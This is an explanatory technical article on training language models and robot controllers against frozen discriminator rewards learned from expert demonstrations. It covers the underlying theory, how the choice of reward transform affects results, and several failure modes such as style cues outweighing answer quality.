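# Fixed rewards learned by telling expert data from model samples, and how reliably a policy can be optimised against them

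## The procedure and the ideas behind it

A frozen discriminator reward is a training signal for a language model or a robot's controller, learned from examples of expert behaviour. Developers train a classifier to tell the expert's sequences from those a model generated. They then stop updating the classifier and use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and shifts towards the ones that earn more. The technique belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward from behaviour when nobody can write a good one down. It works only if the model gets close to the expert before it finds outputs that score well just because the classifier is wrong about them.

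Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describe a typical case in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They wanted a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer differently depending on whether an adult or a child was asking. They took 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answer each prompt twice, once per audience, which gave them 4,000 good answers. The small model's own answers were worse. In one reply to a child, it called using animals as weapons unethical and then listed ways to fight with a pipe. A program cannot check whether an answer suits a child the way it can check a sum.

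The GPT-5.1 answers are called demonstrations, or expert data, which are sequences from the person or stronger model whose behaviour the developers want to reproduce. The small model is the policy, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The obvious way to use the demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in GPT-5.1's answer, given the tokens before it.

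Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the score should be higher for better responses. Here the reward model is a discriminator, a classifier whose output $D(x,y)$ estimates the probability that a response came from GPT-5.1 rather than the small model. A policy-gradient method has the small model write responses, scores them, and changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction of the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Wiliński and colleagues used GRPO, a later version that draws a group of responses to the same prompt and credits each response with its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

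The objective also includes a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, to keep the policy close to the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's.

### The five steps

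1. Collect demonstrations, each a prompt with the expert's response.
2. Draw negative samples, the responses that the discriminator will learn to score below the demonstrations. They come from a proposal distribution, written $q$. The plainest choice of $q$ is the starting policy, answering the same prompts.
3. Fit the discriminator by maximising $\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1 - D(x,y))]$, which pushes its output towards 1 on demonstrations and towards 0 on negative samples.
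4. Freeze the discriminator and turn its output into a reward. Wiliński and colleagues use $r = \log D$. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use $r = \log D - \log(1-D)$, which is the classifier's raw output before a sigmoid function squashes it into a probability, and which in the ideal case equals the log-density ratio between the expert and $q$.
5. Run policy-gradient training to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, without touching $D$ again.

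After step 4, training no longer uses the expert's answers directly. The policy can learn anything more about GPT-5.1 only through $D$, so it cannot learn a difference that $D$ missed, and if $D$ gave a difference the wrong weight, the policy learns that error. In the case above, $D$ is also very small. It is a separate logistic regression for each audience, on eight numbers that describe a response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a larger language model, the shares of five topics, and length. Wiliński and colleagues ran the frozen procedure as a comparison. Their main recipe adds refitting, in which they updated the discriminator on fresh policy samples while the policy trained.

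### Why not stop at supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses the same 4,000 answers and needs much less machinery, so learning a reward first needs a justification. The usual one is that a reward lets the policy train on its own text. During SFT the policy always continues the expert's partial answer, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake then leads to text that no demonstration covered, where the policy is more likely to make another. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give this compounding error as the reason why behavioural cloning, the robotics name for the same supervised approach, tends to succeed only with a lot of data. Sun and van der Schaar apply the argument to language models. They add that text is convenient for this kind of training because the environment only appends each chosen token to the previous ones, so the model can generate as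 many complete answers as it needs without further input from the expert.

It is unclear how much compounding error matters for text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classical result that a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of the sequence length. The tutorial also cites newer work in which exactly minimising the SFT loss gives guarantees that do not worsen with length. Nobody can minimise a neural network's loss exactly, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of the remaining error's effect. Compounding error is therefore a plausible but unsettled reason to train language models on their own samples.

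A better argument, at least for small models, is that the two objectives penalise different errors. SFT penalises the policy for giving low probability to anything the expert wrote. A model too weak to match all of it spreads its probability widely, and some of it goes to answers the expert would never give. Training on the policy's own samples against a discriminator comes closer to the opposite objective, which penalises the policy for producing what the expert would not. This is consistent with Sun and van der Schaar's results from fine-tuning models on GPT-4's answers. SFT beat the demonstrator on a harmlessness task, where few kinds of answer are acceptable, but fell short of it on a helpfulness task, where good answers vary a great deal.

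SFT also doesn't produce a scoring function. A discriminator can rank several candidate answers at inference time (best-of-N selection) and score answers to prompts that have no expert answer. If it is simple enough, a person can also read its weights.

The results of Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the reward works better as an addition to SFT than as a replacement for it. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare each trained policy with the original, and excluded ties. SFT alone won 79.0% of comparisons, the discriminator reward alone 72.1%, and SFT followed by the reward 85.8%. With only 500 demonstrations, the reward alone did better than SFT alone, 64.6% to 57.9%, although the confidence intervals just overlap. When they skipped the discriminator and rewarded the fine-tuned policy directly with the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, its win rate fell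 to 73.8%, below that of SFT alone. On a second model, Gemma 3-4B, however, the direct reward had a higher win rate than the learned one, 75.9% to 61.8%.

### Why freeze the reward

Every figure for the discriminator reward in that comparison comes from the refitted version, and the frozen version did worse after SFT. One argument for freezing the reward anyway is that refitting can cause problems. Sun and van der Schaar say that adversarial training, in which the discriminator and policy keep updating against each other, is unstable and takes a lot of computation, and they designed their method to avoid it.

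*Right in the Right Way* (2026) illustrates the work of keeping a discriminator up to date. Its discriminator is built on the same language-model backbone as the policy, so refitting it amounts to training a second language model alongside the first. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before policy updates begin. It then trains on a mixture of recent and old policy samples, because adversarial training is prone to mode cycling and forgetting. The policy can drop a pattern once the discriminator penalises it, then return to it when the discriminator can no longer detect it.

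A reward that changes during training also makes the training curves hard to interpret. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained the policy and discriminator jointly after a 250-step warm-up. It found that the learned reward could rise, or the discriminator's accuracy fall towards chance, with no lasting gain in correct answers on held-out questions. Under joint training, such a curve has at least two possible explanations, a better policy or a worse discriminator, and freezing the discriminator rules out the second. Developers can also test a fixed discriminator once, publish its weights, and know that every later training step used the function they tested.

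Some evidence for freezing the reward applies only loosely to discriminators. *LVRPO* (2026), which trains a model that handles both text and images, compared a frozen reward with one that kept learning alongside the policy. Within 1,500 steps, the learning reward had drifted so far that it scored checkerboard noise above natural images, while the frozen run stayed sensible. But that reward was an image-text matching score, which demonstrations could not correct as they could a discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from refitting their discriminator, an eight-number logistic regression that takes very little compute to refit. The stability and compute arguments for freezing are probably strongest when the discriminator is a large network.

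### Where the idea comes from

The loop of finding a reward, training on it and repeating is more than twenty years old. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. Each round of their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert scores higher than every policy found so far, then trains a new policy on those weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay comparing this scheme with a later proposal, describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from all earlier policies, and the next policy as trained to be classified as the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs close to the expert, even if it never finds the expert's true reward. This guarantee doesn't cover the frozen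 procedure, which goes through the loop only once.

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and real experts are inconsistent. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dealt with both problems by treating demonstrations as random draws. In their model the expert produces a sequence $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau) = e^{-c(\tau)}/Z$, where $c$ is a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-c}$ over every possible sequence. Computing $Z$ is infeasible for large problems, so later methods estimated it using samples from another distribution, which is the $q$ in step 2.

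Earlier methods fixed the sampling distribution in advance. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) drew samples from the policy in training and refitted the cost as the policy changed. It also included an early test of freezing the cost, in which a new policy was optimised from scratch against the finished version. When a robot arm learned to pour almonds into a cup at positions the demonstrations had not covered, the policy trained alongside the changing cost succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, compared with 34% for the new policy. Both reached 100% on an easier task, placing a dish in a rack. Finn and colleagues attribute the gap to the learned costs fitting the demonstrations only locally. The pouring test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the finished cost had to handle new cup positions as well as a new policy.

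In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. Ho and Ermon turned this into an imitation method, with the policy as the generator. Their algorithm alternates between one step on the discriminator and one on the policy. On most of their harder simulated control tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance from small sets of demonstrations.

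Ho and Ermon show that, in the idealised case, running reinforcement learning once on the final cost from inverse reinforcement learning recovers the expert's behaviour exactly. This seems to favour a fixed reward, but that cost solves a problem that already accounts for the policy's best responses. The discriminator in step 3 has been trained against only the starting policy, and Ho and Ermon describe a discriminator as a local cost function.

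Most methods in this lineage update the reward as the policy changes. Sun and van der Schaar are the exception, because they kept their discriminator fixed. However, they used it mainly for best-of-N selection, which optimises against the score much less strongly than policy-gradient training does.

### Rewards from demonstrations and rewards from preferences

The reward models behind most chatbots are learned from human comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a language model writes four responses to a prompt, a person picks the best, and a reward model learns to predict the pick. Policy training then proceeds much as in step 5. Here too, the reward can be fixed or moving. When the researchers kept collecting labels during training, they periodically retrained the reward model.

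A preference label records a person's judgement of quality, whereas a demonstration label records only where the text came from. Zeng and colleagues describe reward learning from demonstrations as preference learning in which the expert's text always wins and the model's text always loses, which is reasonable as long as the expert data are good. Sun and van der Schaar point out that both responses in preference data come from the same model, so the reward model cannot succeed by recognising the author. A discriminator trained on demonstrations can succeed that way if GPT-5.1 has some formatting habit that the small model lacks. The discriminator is also never trained to rank two of the policy's own responses, although GRPO will use it to make that comparison thousands of times.

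Learning a reward from expert demonstrations doesn't require anyone to compare responses. Sun and van der Schaar give the cost and noise of preference labels as a main reason to prefer demonstrations, while Zeng and colleagues consider demonstrations more expensive than preference labels. The answer presumably depends on the expert, since it costs much less to have GPT-5.1 answer 4,000 prompts than to have a physician do it.

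Pairs of expert and policy answers can also be used to train a policy without a separate reward model. Wiliński and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. The resulting policy won 46.9% of comparisons when training started from the original model and 82.0% when it started after SFT, a few points behind the refitted discriminator. However, DPO produced no separate score to inspect.

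### Fidelity and optimisability

A frozen reward is reliable if it has both reward fidelity and optimisability. Reward fidelity is how well the score ranks responses by the quality the developers wanted. For example, the better of two answers to a child's question should get the higher score. Optimisability is whether policy-gradient training on the score steadily improves that quality.

The discriminator can rank the starting policy's answers correctly but give them nearly identical scores if they all look about equally unlike GPT-5.1's. A method such as REINFORCE then gets very little signal about how to change the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies this problem through reward variance, the spread of scores across the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt.

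Fidelity also depends on the set of responses being judged, and training changes that set. A frozen discriminator keeps scoring the policy's later responses with the weights it learned from the earliest ones.

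## What the discriminator's score measures

In the ideal case, the discriminator's score is the log-density ratio, $\log \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$, where $p_E$ is the expert's distribution over responses and $q$ is the proposal distribution. A response scores 0 if the expert and $q$ are equally likely to produce it, and about 0.69 if the expert is twice as likely to. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that a response is good.

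### The two usual losses

The logistic loss from step 3 of the procedure applies to one response at a time. The logit, written $\ell$, is the classifier's output before the sigmoid, so $D = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$.

The Bradley-Terry loss applies to pairs. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952 for paired comparisons. In it, the probability that one item beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. To train a discriminator this way, developers take an expert response $y_E$ and a negative sample $y_q$ to the same prompt, count the expert's as the winner, and minimise

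$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_q)-r(x,y_E)}\right)\right].$$

The loss is small when the expert's response scores much higher than the other response. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this loss to train a discriminator on responses from a stronger model and a student. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) use the same loss in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* and work out what the resulting score means.

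### What each loss learns

If a discriminator is trained with the logistic loss on equal numbers of demonstrations and negative samples, and can take any value at any response, then a response $y$ contributes $p_E \log D + q \log(1-D)$ to the objective. The derivative with respect to $D$, $p_E/D - q/(1-D)$, is zero when $D = p_E/(p_E+q)$. The odds $D/(1-D)$ then equal $p_E/q$, so the logit is $\log(p_E/q)$.

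*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes that the discriminator's odds need a correction for the class proportions when the classes are unequal in size. For example, training on four negative samples per demonstration lowers every logit by $\log 4$. This shift doesn't change the ranking of responses. If the reward is the logit itself, the shift cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but it generally doesn't cancel if the reward is a nonlinear function of the logit, such as $\log D$.

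For the Bradley-Terry loss, Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. Their proof fixes a prompt and assumes a finite list of possible responses, each with positive probability under both distributions. Write $p_i$, $q_i$ and $r_i$ for the expert's probability, the proposal's probability and the score of response $i$.

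1. A training pair consists of expert response $i$ and negative sample $j$ with probability $p_i q_j$. The loss is therefore the sum over all $i$ and $j$ of $p_i q_j \log(1+e^{r_j - r_i})$.
2. Two different responses $i$ and $j$ can meet in two ways, because either one can be the expert's. If $d = r_i - r_j$ is the gap between their scores, together the two cases contribute $p_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + p_j q_i \log(1+e^{d})$.
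3. The first term falls as $d$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, where $e^d = \frac{p_i q_j}{p_j q_i}$. Taking logs gives $d = \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$.
4. Every pair of responses now has its own ideal gap, and in principle these gaps could conflict. They don't, because the scores $r_i = \log(p_i/q_i) + c$ produce all of them at once. These scores minimise every pair's contribution and so minimise the whole loss. Any other scores, apart from a change in $c$, would get at least one gap wrong.

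The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it leaves the constant $c(x)$ undetermined. GRPO also only compares responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ has no effect on its updates. But $c(x)$ can differ between prompts, which makes it meaningless to compare Bradley-Terry scores across them, for instance to find the prompts on which the policy is furthest from the expert.

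The logistic loss removes this freedom, but it may require a more expressive discriminator. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analysed a classification loss and a ranking loss of the same two kinds, used to fit probability models of text. With enough data, the ranking loss converges to the correct probabilities whenever the model can represent them. The classification loss is only sure to do so if the score can also absorb a separate normalising constant for every input. Their setting differs somewhat because the distribution of the negative samples is known, but a similar limitation probably applies here. A small discriminator may be able to rank the responses to each prompt but not to get the overall level of the scores right for every prompt. Under the logistic loss, these errors in level can distort the ranking too.

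Real discriminators fall short of the ideal case. The eight-number discriminator of Wiliński and colleagues can at best learn the density ratio of those eight numbers, so it gives two responses with the same numbers the same score, even if they differ in other ways. It is a logistic regression on the numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it can't fully learn even that ratio. Wiliński and colleagues show that it can't separate the expert from the policy once the average of each of these terms is the same for both.

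### A two-type example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a prompt that has only two types of response, A and B. The expert gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the proposal distribution reverses these probabilities. A scores $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$ and B scores $\log(0.2/0.8) = -\log 4$, a gap of $\log 16$, or about 2.77.

Now suppose the negative samples come from a model that gives A and B equally often. The expert hasn't changed, but A scores $\log 1.6$ and B scores $\log 0.4$, so the gap falls to $\log 4$, about 1.39. The table extends the example to other proposals.

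| Proposal (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| (0.35, 0.65) | 0.83 | −1.18 | 2.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | −0.12 | 0.69 | −0.81 |

The gap always equals the expert's log-odds of A over B minus the proposal's, so the reward depends on the negative samples exactly as much as on the expert. In the last row, the expert still prefers A four to one, but B gets the higher score because the proposal overproduces A. A policy that behaves like the proposal should produce B more often, so the scores are correct for adjusting that policy, but they don't show which answer is better.

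GRPO would hide most of this if there were only two types, because it divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps only the sign of the gap. When there are many types, changing the proposal shrinks some gaps more than others, so the updates change even if the order of the types doesn't.

A frozen score also continues to reflect the proposal after the policy has changed. A policy that started at (0.2, 0.8) and reached (0.8, 0.2) would match the expert exactly, yet the frozen score would still be 2.77 higher for A than for B. The choice of proposal is therefore a design decision, and it has long been difficult. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) discussed robots whose reward is a classifier for desired and undesired states, and considered it unclear how to sample the undesired ones correctly.

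### Turning the score into a reward

Besides the logit and $\log D$, developers often use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, especially in robotics. All three rise with $D$, so they rank responses identically, and best-of-N selection picks the same response with any of them. They differ in their range and in the values of $D$ at which they are steep.

| Reward | Range | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ | $D=0.99$ |
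|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Unbounded in both directions | −4.60 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| $\log D$ | At most 0, unbounded below | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | At least 0, unbounded above | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

Raising the discriminator's output $D$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 2.3 under $-\log(1-D)$, but only by about 0.1 under $\log D$, which mostly distinguishes bad responses from mediocre ones. The cap on $\log D$ seems useful for a frozen reward, since no discriminator error can push the reward above 0. The cap gives less protection when training uses GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Even if every response in a group scores between −0.11 and −0.01, this division scales the small differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

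The theoretical arguments for choosing one transform over another mostly concern refitted discriminators. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the divergence between expert and policy that each transform reduces. The logit reduces the KL divergence, and $-\log(1-D)$ reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. These results require $q$ to be the current policy, which for a frozen discriminator is true only at the start. Wiliński and colleagues also caution that the usual argument for $\log D$, that it gives an image generator stronger gradients, doesn't apply to policy-gradient training, where the reward is just a number attached to a sample.

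### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The sign of the reward matters when the policy can influence how long an episode lasts. In robotics and games, the discriminator usually scores every step, and the policy maximises the total. Ending the episode is equivalent to receiving zero reward from then on. Regardless of what the expert does, the policy therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the reward is positive at every step, and by ending it quickly if the reward is always negative.

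*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the reward $-\log(1-D)$ favours a detour over the expert's route. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so an ideal discriminator gives it $D=1/2$ and a reward of 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, which gives $D=2/3$ and a reward of 1.10. The expert never moves back, so that step earns 0. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, even though the discriminator has made no mistake.

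The reward $\log D$ is biased towards ending episodes early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it in grid worlds where an episode can end without success. In one, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. Agents trained on $\log D$ settled on poor policies in such tasks. The bias helps in simpler worlds, where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Agents learned the task in these worlds without any demonstrations, with $D$ fixed at 0.5 everywhere.

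This makes good results hard to interpret, because they may have little to do with what the discriminator learned. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that in some environments a constant reward can do better than a learned one with the wrong bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose the problem. They are identical except that every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards short or long episodes does well on one and badly on the other.

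Jena and colleagues recommend the logit because it can be positive or negative. In their idealised case, where every expert action earns $R$ and every other action earns $-R$, neither looping nor quitting early beats following the expert. Real logits are less balanced, since the ideal logit averaged over samples from $q$ equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_E)$, which is negative unless $q$ matches the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues accordingly warn that, early in training, agents rewarded with the logit also learn to finish early.

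The results of Chirra and colleagues fit this. The logit did slightly better than $-\log(1-D)$ on simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, but did poorly on small arcade games that could end at any time. They attribute the poor results to mostly negative rewards. A frozen logit's average reward would start out just as negative but could turn positive as the policy improves, so the bias might change direction during training.

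Most language-model versions avoid this problem because the discriminator gives a single score to the finished response, so a long answer receives no more rewards or penalties than a short one. If developers instead scored every token, or every turn of a long task, and added up the scores, $-\log(1-D)$ would favour long outputs and $\log D$ would favour short ones.

### Typical of the expert, not good

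A high score means that a response is more typical of the expert than of $q$. Ma and colleagues similarly describe the score as favouring responses characteristic of the teacher relative to the student's. A high score often indicates quality, because the developers chose the expert for being better than the policy. But the ratio contains no term for quality, and score and quality can diverge in several ways.

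A brilliant answer that the expert would almost never write has a tiny $p_E$, so it scores low unless $q$ is even smaller. The same is true of a correct answer in a style the expert rarely uses. If the expert is GPT-5.1 and it always uses an example when explaining a point to a child, the policy's score may well fall when it finds a clear explanation without one. Anything the expert and the policy do equally often adds nothing to the score, however valuable it is.

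Suppose, for example, that the expert answers correctly 95% of the time and the policy 90% of the time. The expert opens with a one-line summary in 90% of its answers and the policy in 5%, and for both, using a summary is independent of correctness. A correct answer adds $\log(0.95/0.90)$, or 0.05, to the score, and a wrong one subtracts 0.69. Including the summary adds 2.89, and omitting it subtracts 2.25. A wrong answer with a summary therefore scores 2.2, while a correct answer without one scores −2.2. Even a perfect discriminator would assign these scores, because the summary is much better evidence than correctness of who wrote the answer.

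The strongest reason to treat the score as a measure of quality comes from the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. If experts followed this model, $\log p_E(y \mid x)$ would equal the true reward $R(x,y)$ up to a constant for each prompt. But the discriminator's score would be $R(x,y) - \log q(y \mid x)$ plus a constant, which is the true reward plus a bonus for responses that $q$ rarely produces. To recover $R$, developers would have to add $\log q$ back, which they can do when $q$ is a model whose probabilities they can compute. The standard reward omits this correction and so includes the bonus.

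### Responses outside the data

The theorem assumes that both distributions give every response some probability. If only the expert ever produces a response, its ideal score is infinite, and if only $q$ does, it is minus infinity. If neither does, the response contributes nothing to the loss, so any score is optimal. Although a language model formally gives every string some probability, a few thousand samples cover almost none of the possible responses, and the discriminator's score on the rest depends on how it generalises.

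A classifier's estimate of the density ratio can be badly wrong even in one dimension. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves of equal width, centred on $m$ and $-m$. The true log ratio is a straight line with slope $2m$. If the curves are far enough apart, finite samples from them won't overlap. A logistic classifier can then always reduce its loss by making the line steeper, so the fitted slope grows without limit and the estimated ratio is wildly wrong, even though the classifier separates the samples perfectly.

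Flexible networks can also make severe extrapolation errors when the two distributions cover different regions, as Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) warn in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*. They note that a simple network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, continues in a straight line outside its data. They estimate $p/(\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}q)$ instead, which always lies between 0 and 2. This equals $2D$ in the notation used here, so using $D$ as the reward would keep an extrapolated score from growing without limit.

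The discriminator's score can be wrong for answers unlike any in its training data. If the expert's answers were somewhat longer than the policy's, a network that extrapolates linearly may score an answer above all the demonstrations when it is three times as long as the longest one. Training doesn't correct this, because neither the expert data nor the samples from $q$ include such an answer. A bounded transform limits the answer's reward but still ranks it first.

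## Choosing the expert examples and what the discriminator may see

The main risk in choosing the data is that the discriminator learns to identify which model wrote an answer and learns nothing about the answer's quality. If GPT-5.1 puts a bold heading on almost every answer and the small model hardly ever does, the discriminator can reach a very low loss by checking only for the heading. Further training then does little to teach it whether the advice under the heading is good. Length and characteristic phrases can reveal the source in the same way.

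When the discriminator identifies expert texts by a feature such as headings, the damage depends on how often the policy produces that feature. If none of the policy's responses has a heading, they all lose the same amount of score, and their ranking depends on whatever other cues the discriminator learned. If headings appear occasionally, GRPO will make them more common whether or not the answers improve. Developers can change which texts count as expert or limit how much of those texts the discriminator sees.

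### Which texts count as expert

Sun and van der Schaar's paper, first posted in May 2024, seems to be the first direct study of this problem in language models. They also call it the first work to align a language model by inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations. That is debatable, because *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), from the same month, also learns a reward from demonstrations, although it trains the reward and the policy together.

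Sun and van der Schaar compared three ways of pairing positive and negative examples:

- Init-Demo uses the demonstrations as positives and the initial model's responses as negatives. This is the plain procedure.
- SFT-Demo also uses the demonstrations as positives, but its negatives come from the model after supervised fine-tuning on those demonstrations.
- Init-SFT uses the fine-tuned model's responses as positives and the initial model's as negatives. The discriminator never sees a demonstration.

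They expected Init-SFT to work best, because both sets of responses come from versions of one model, and most of the differences between them should be things that fine-tuning taught. In Init-Demo, the demonstrator is a different model from the one in training, and its own verbs and formats can dominate what the discriminator learns. SFT-Demo should be worse still, because fine-tuning has already closed much of the gap in quality, so differences in style make up relatively more of what the discriminator can use.

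The experiments used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for a harmlessness task and Google's Gemma 2B for a helpfulness task. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for Harmless and 42,700 for Helpful. Each discriminator then selected the best of N responses from the fine-tuned model. Sun and van der Schaar scored the selected responses with publicly available reward models, which they call golden reward models. The table gives the average golden score on Harmless.

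| Reward used for selection | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Init-Demo | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| SFT-Demo | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Human preference labels | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

A score unrelated to quality would leave the average flat as N grows. The averages for Init-Demo and SFT-Demo fell, so these discriminators tended to give worse responses higher scores. At N = 50, Init-Demo's top-scoring response beat a response generated without random sampling 19% of the time, compared with about 80% for Init-SFT's.

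The comparison somewhat favours Init-SFT. All the candidates came from the fine-tuned model, which also supplied Init-SFT's positives, but Init-Demo wasn't trained on any responses from that model. A policy that starts from the initial model would at first produce responses like Init-Demo's negatives. Init-Demo might do better there, but this experiment didn't test that.

GPT-4 also judged pairs of responses, and a response had to win in both presentation orders to count as better. Selection with the Init-SFT reward beat the fine-tuned model by 67.7% to 17.6% on Harmless and by 93.2% to 2.9% on Helpful, and the rest were ties. Against selection with a reward model trained on human preferences, it won 42.2% to 22.7% on Harmless but lost 31.8% to 38.3% on Helpful. One weakness is that GPT-4 judged models trained to imitate GPT-4, though this bias probably matters less because all the responses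 came from the same fine-tuned model.

All these results come from best-of-N selection, although Sun and van der Schaar list PPO, a policy-gradient method, as an alternative last step. Selection can only pick from responses that the fine-tuned model already writes, whereas policy-gradient training can make the policy write responses that it almost never wrote before. The success of Init-SFT is therefore evidence that the reward ranks the fine-tuned model's responses well, but much weaker evidence that a policy could be safely trained against that reward.

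### Whether the reward can lead beyond SFT

One objection to Init-SFT is that the discriminator can't learn anything about the expert that fine-tuning missed. Its ideal score is $\log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. Developers have both models, so they can calculate this score without a discriminator. Sun and van der Schaar did this on Harmless and got slightly higher golden scores than with the discriminator at every N (2.38 against 2.33 at N = 50). The discriminator approximates the score with less memory, since the exact calculation requires keeping both models loaded.

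Their reply to the objection is that a policy can extrapolate the reward. The score indicates a direction, from the initial model towards the fine-tuned one, and the policy can continue in that direction after it has passed the fine-tuned model. They support this with the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}).$$

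A policy therefore gets a high average score by being far from the initial model while staying fairly close to the fine-tuned one.

The KL penalty determines how far the extrapolation goes. The policy that maximises the objective in step 5 of the procedure is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, this gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

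Suppose the initial model gives a certain kind of good answer 20% of the time, the fine-tuned model 50% and the expert 80%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives it 80% of the time, matching the expert. With $\beta = 0.5$ this rises to 94%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to almost 100%. Extrapolation can thus recover something that fine-tuning missed, but the reward contains no information about how often the expert gives this kind of answer, so the policy matches the expert only if $\beta$ happens to have the right value.

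Extrapolation also amplifies errors introduced by fine-tuning. For example, a small model might learn from GPT-4 to cite sources without having GPT-4's knowledge of them. If fine-tuning raised the share of answers with an invented source from 10% to 20%, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would invent sources in 56% of its answers, even if GPT-4 never did. A discriminator trained on the demonstrations could penalise this if it could distinguish invented sources from real ones.

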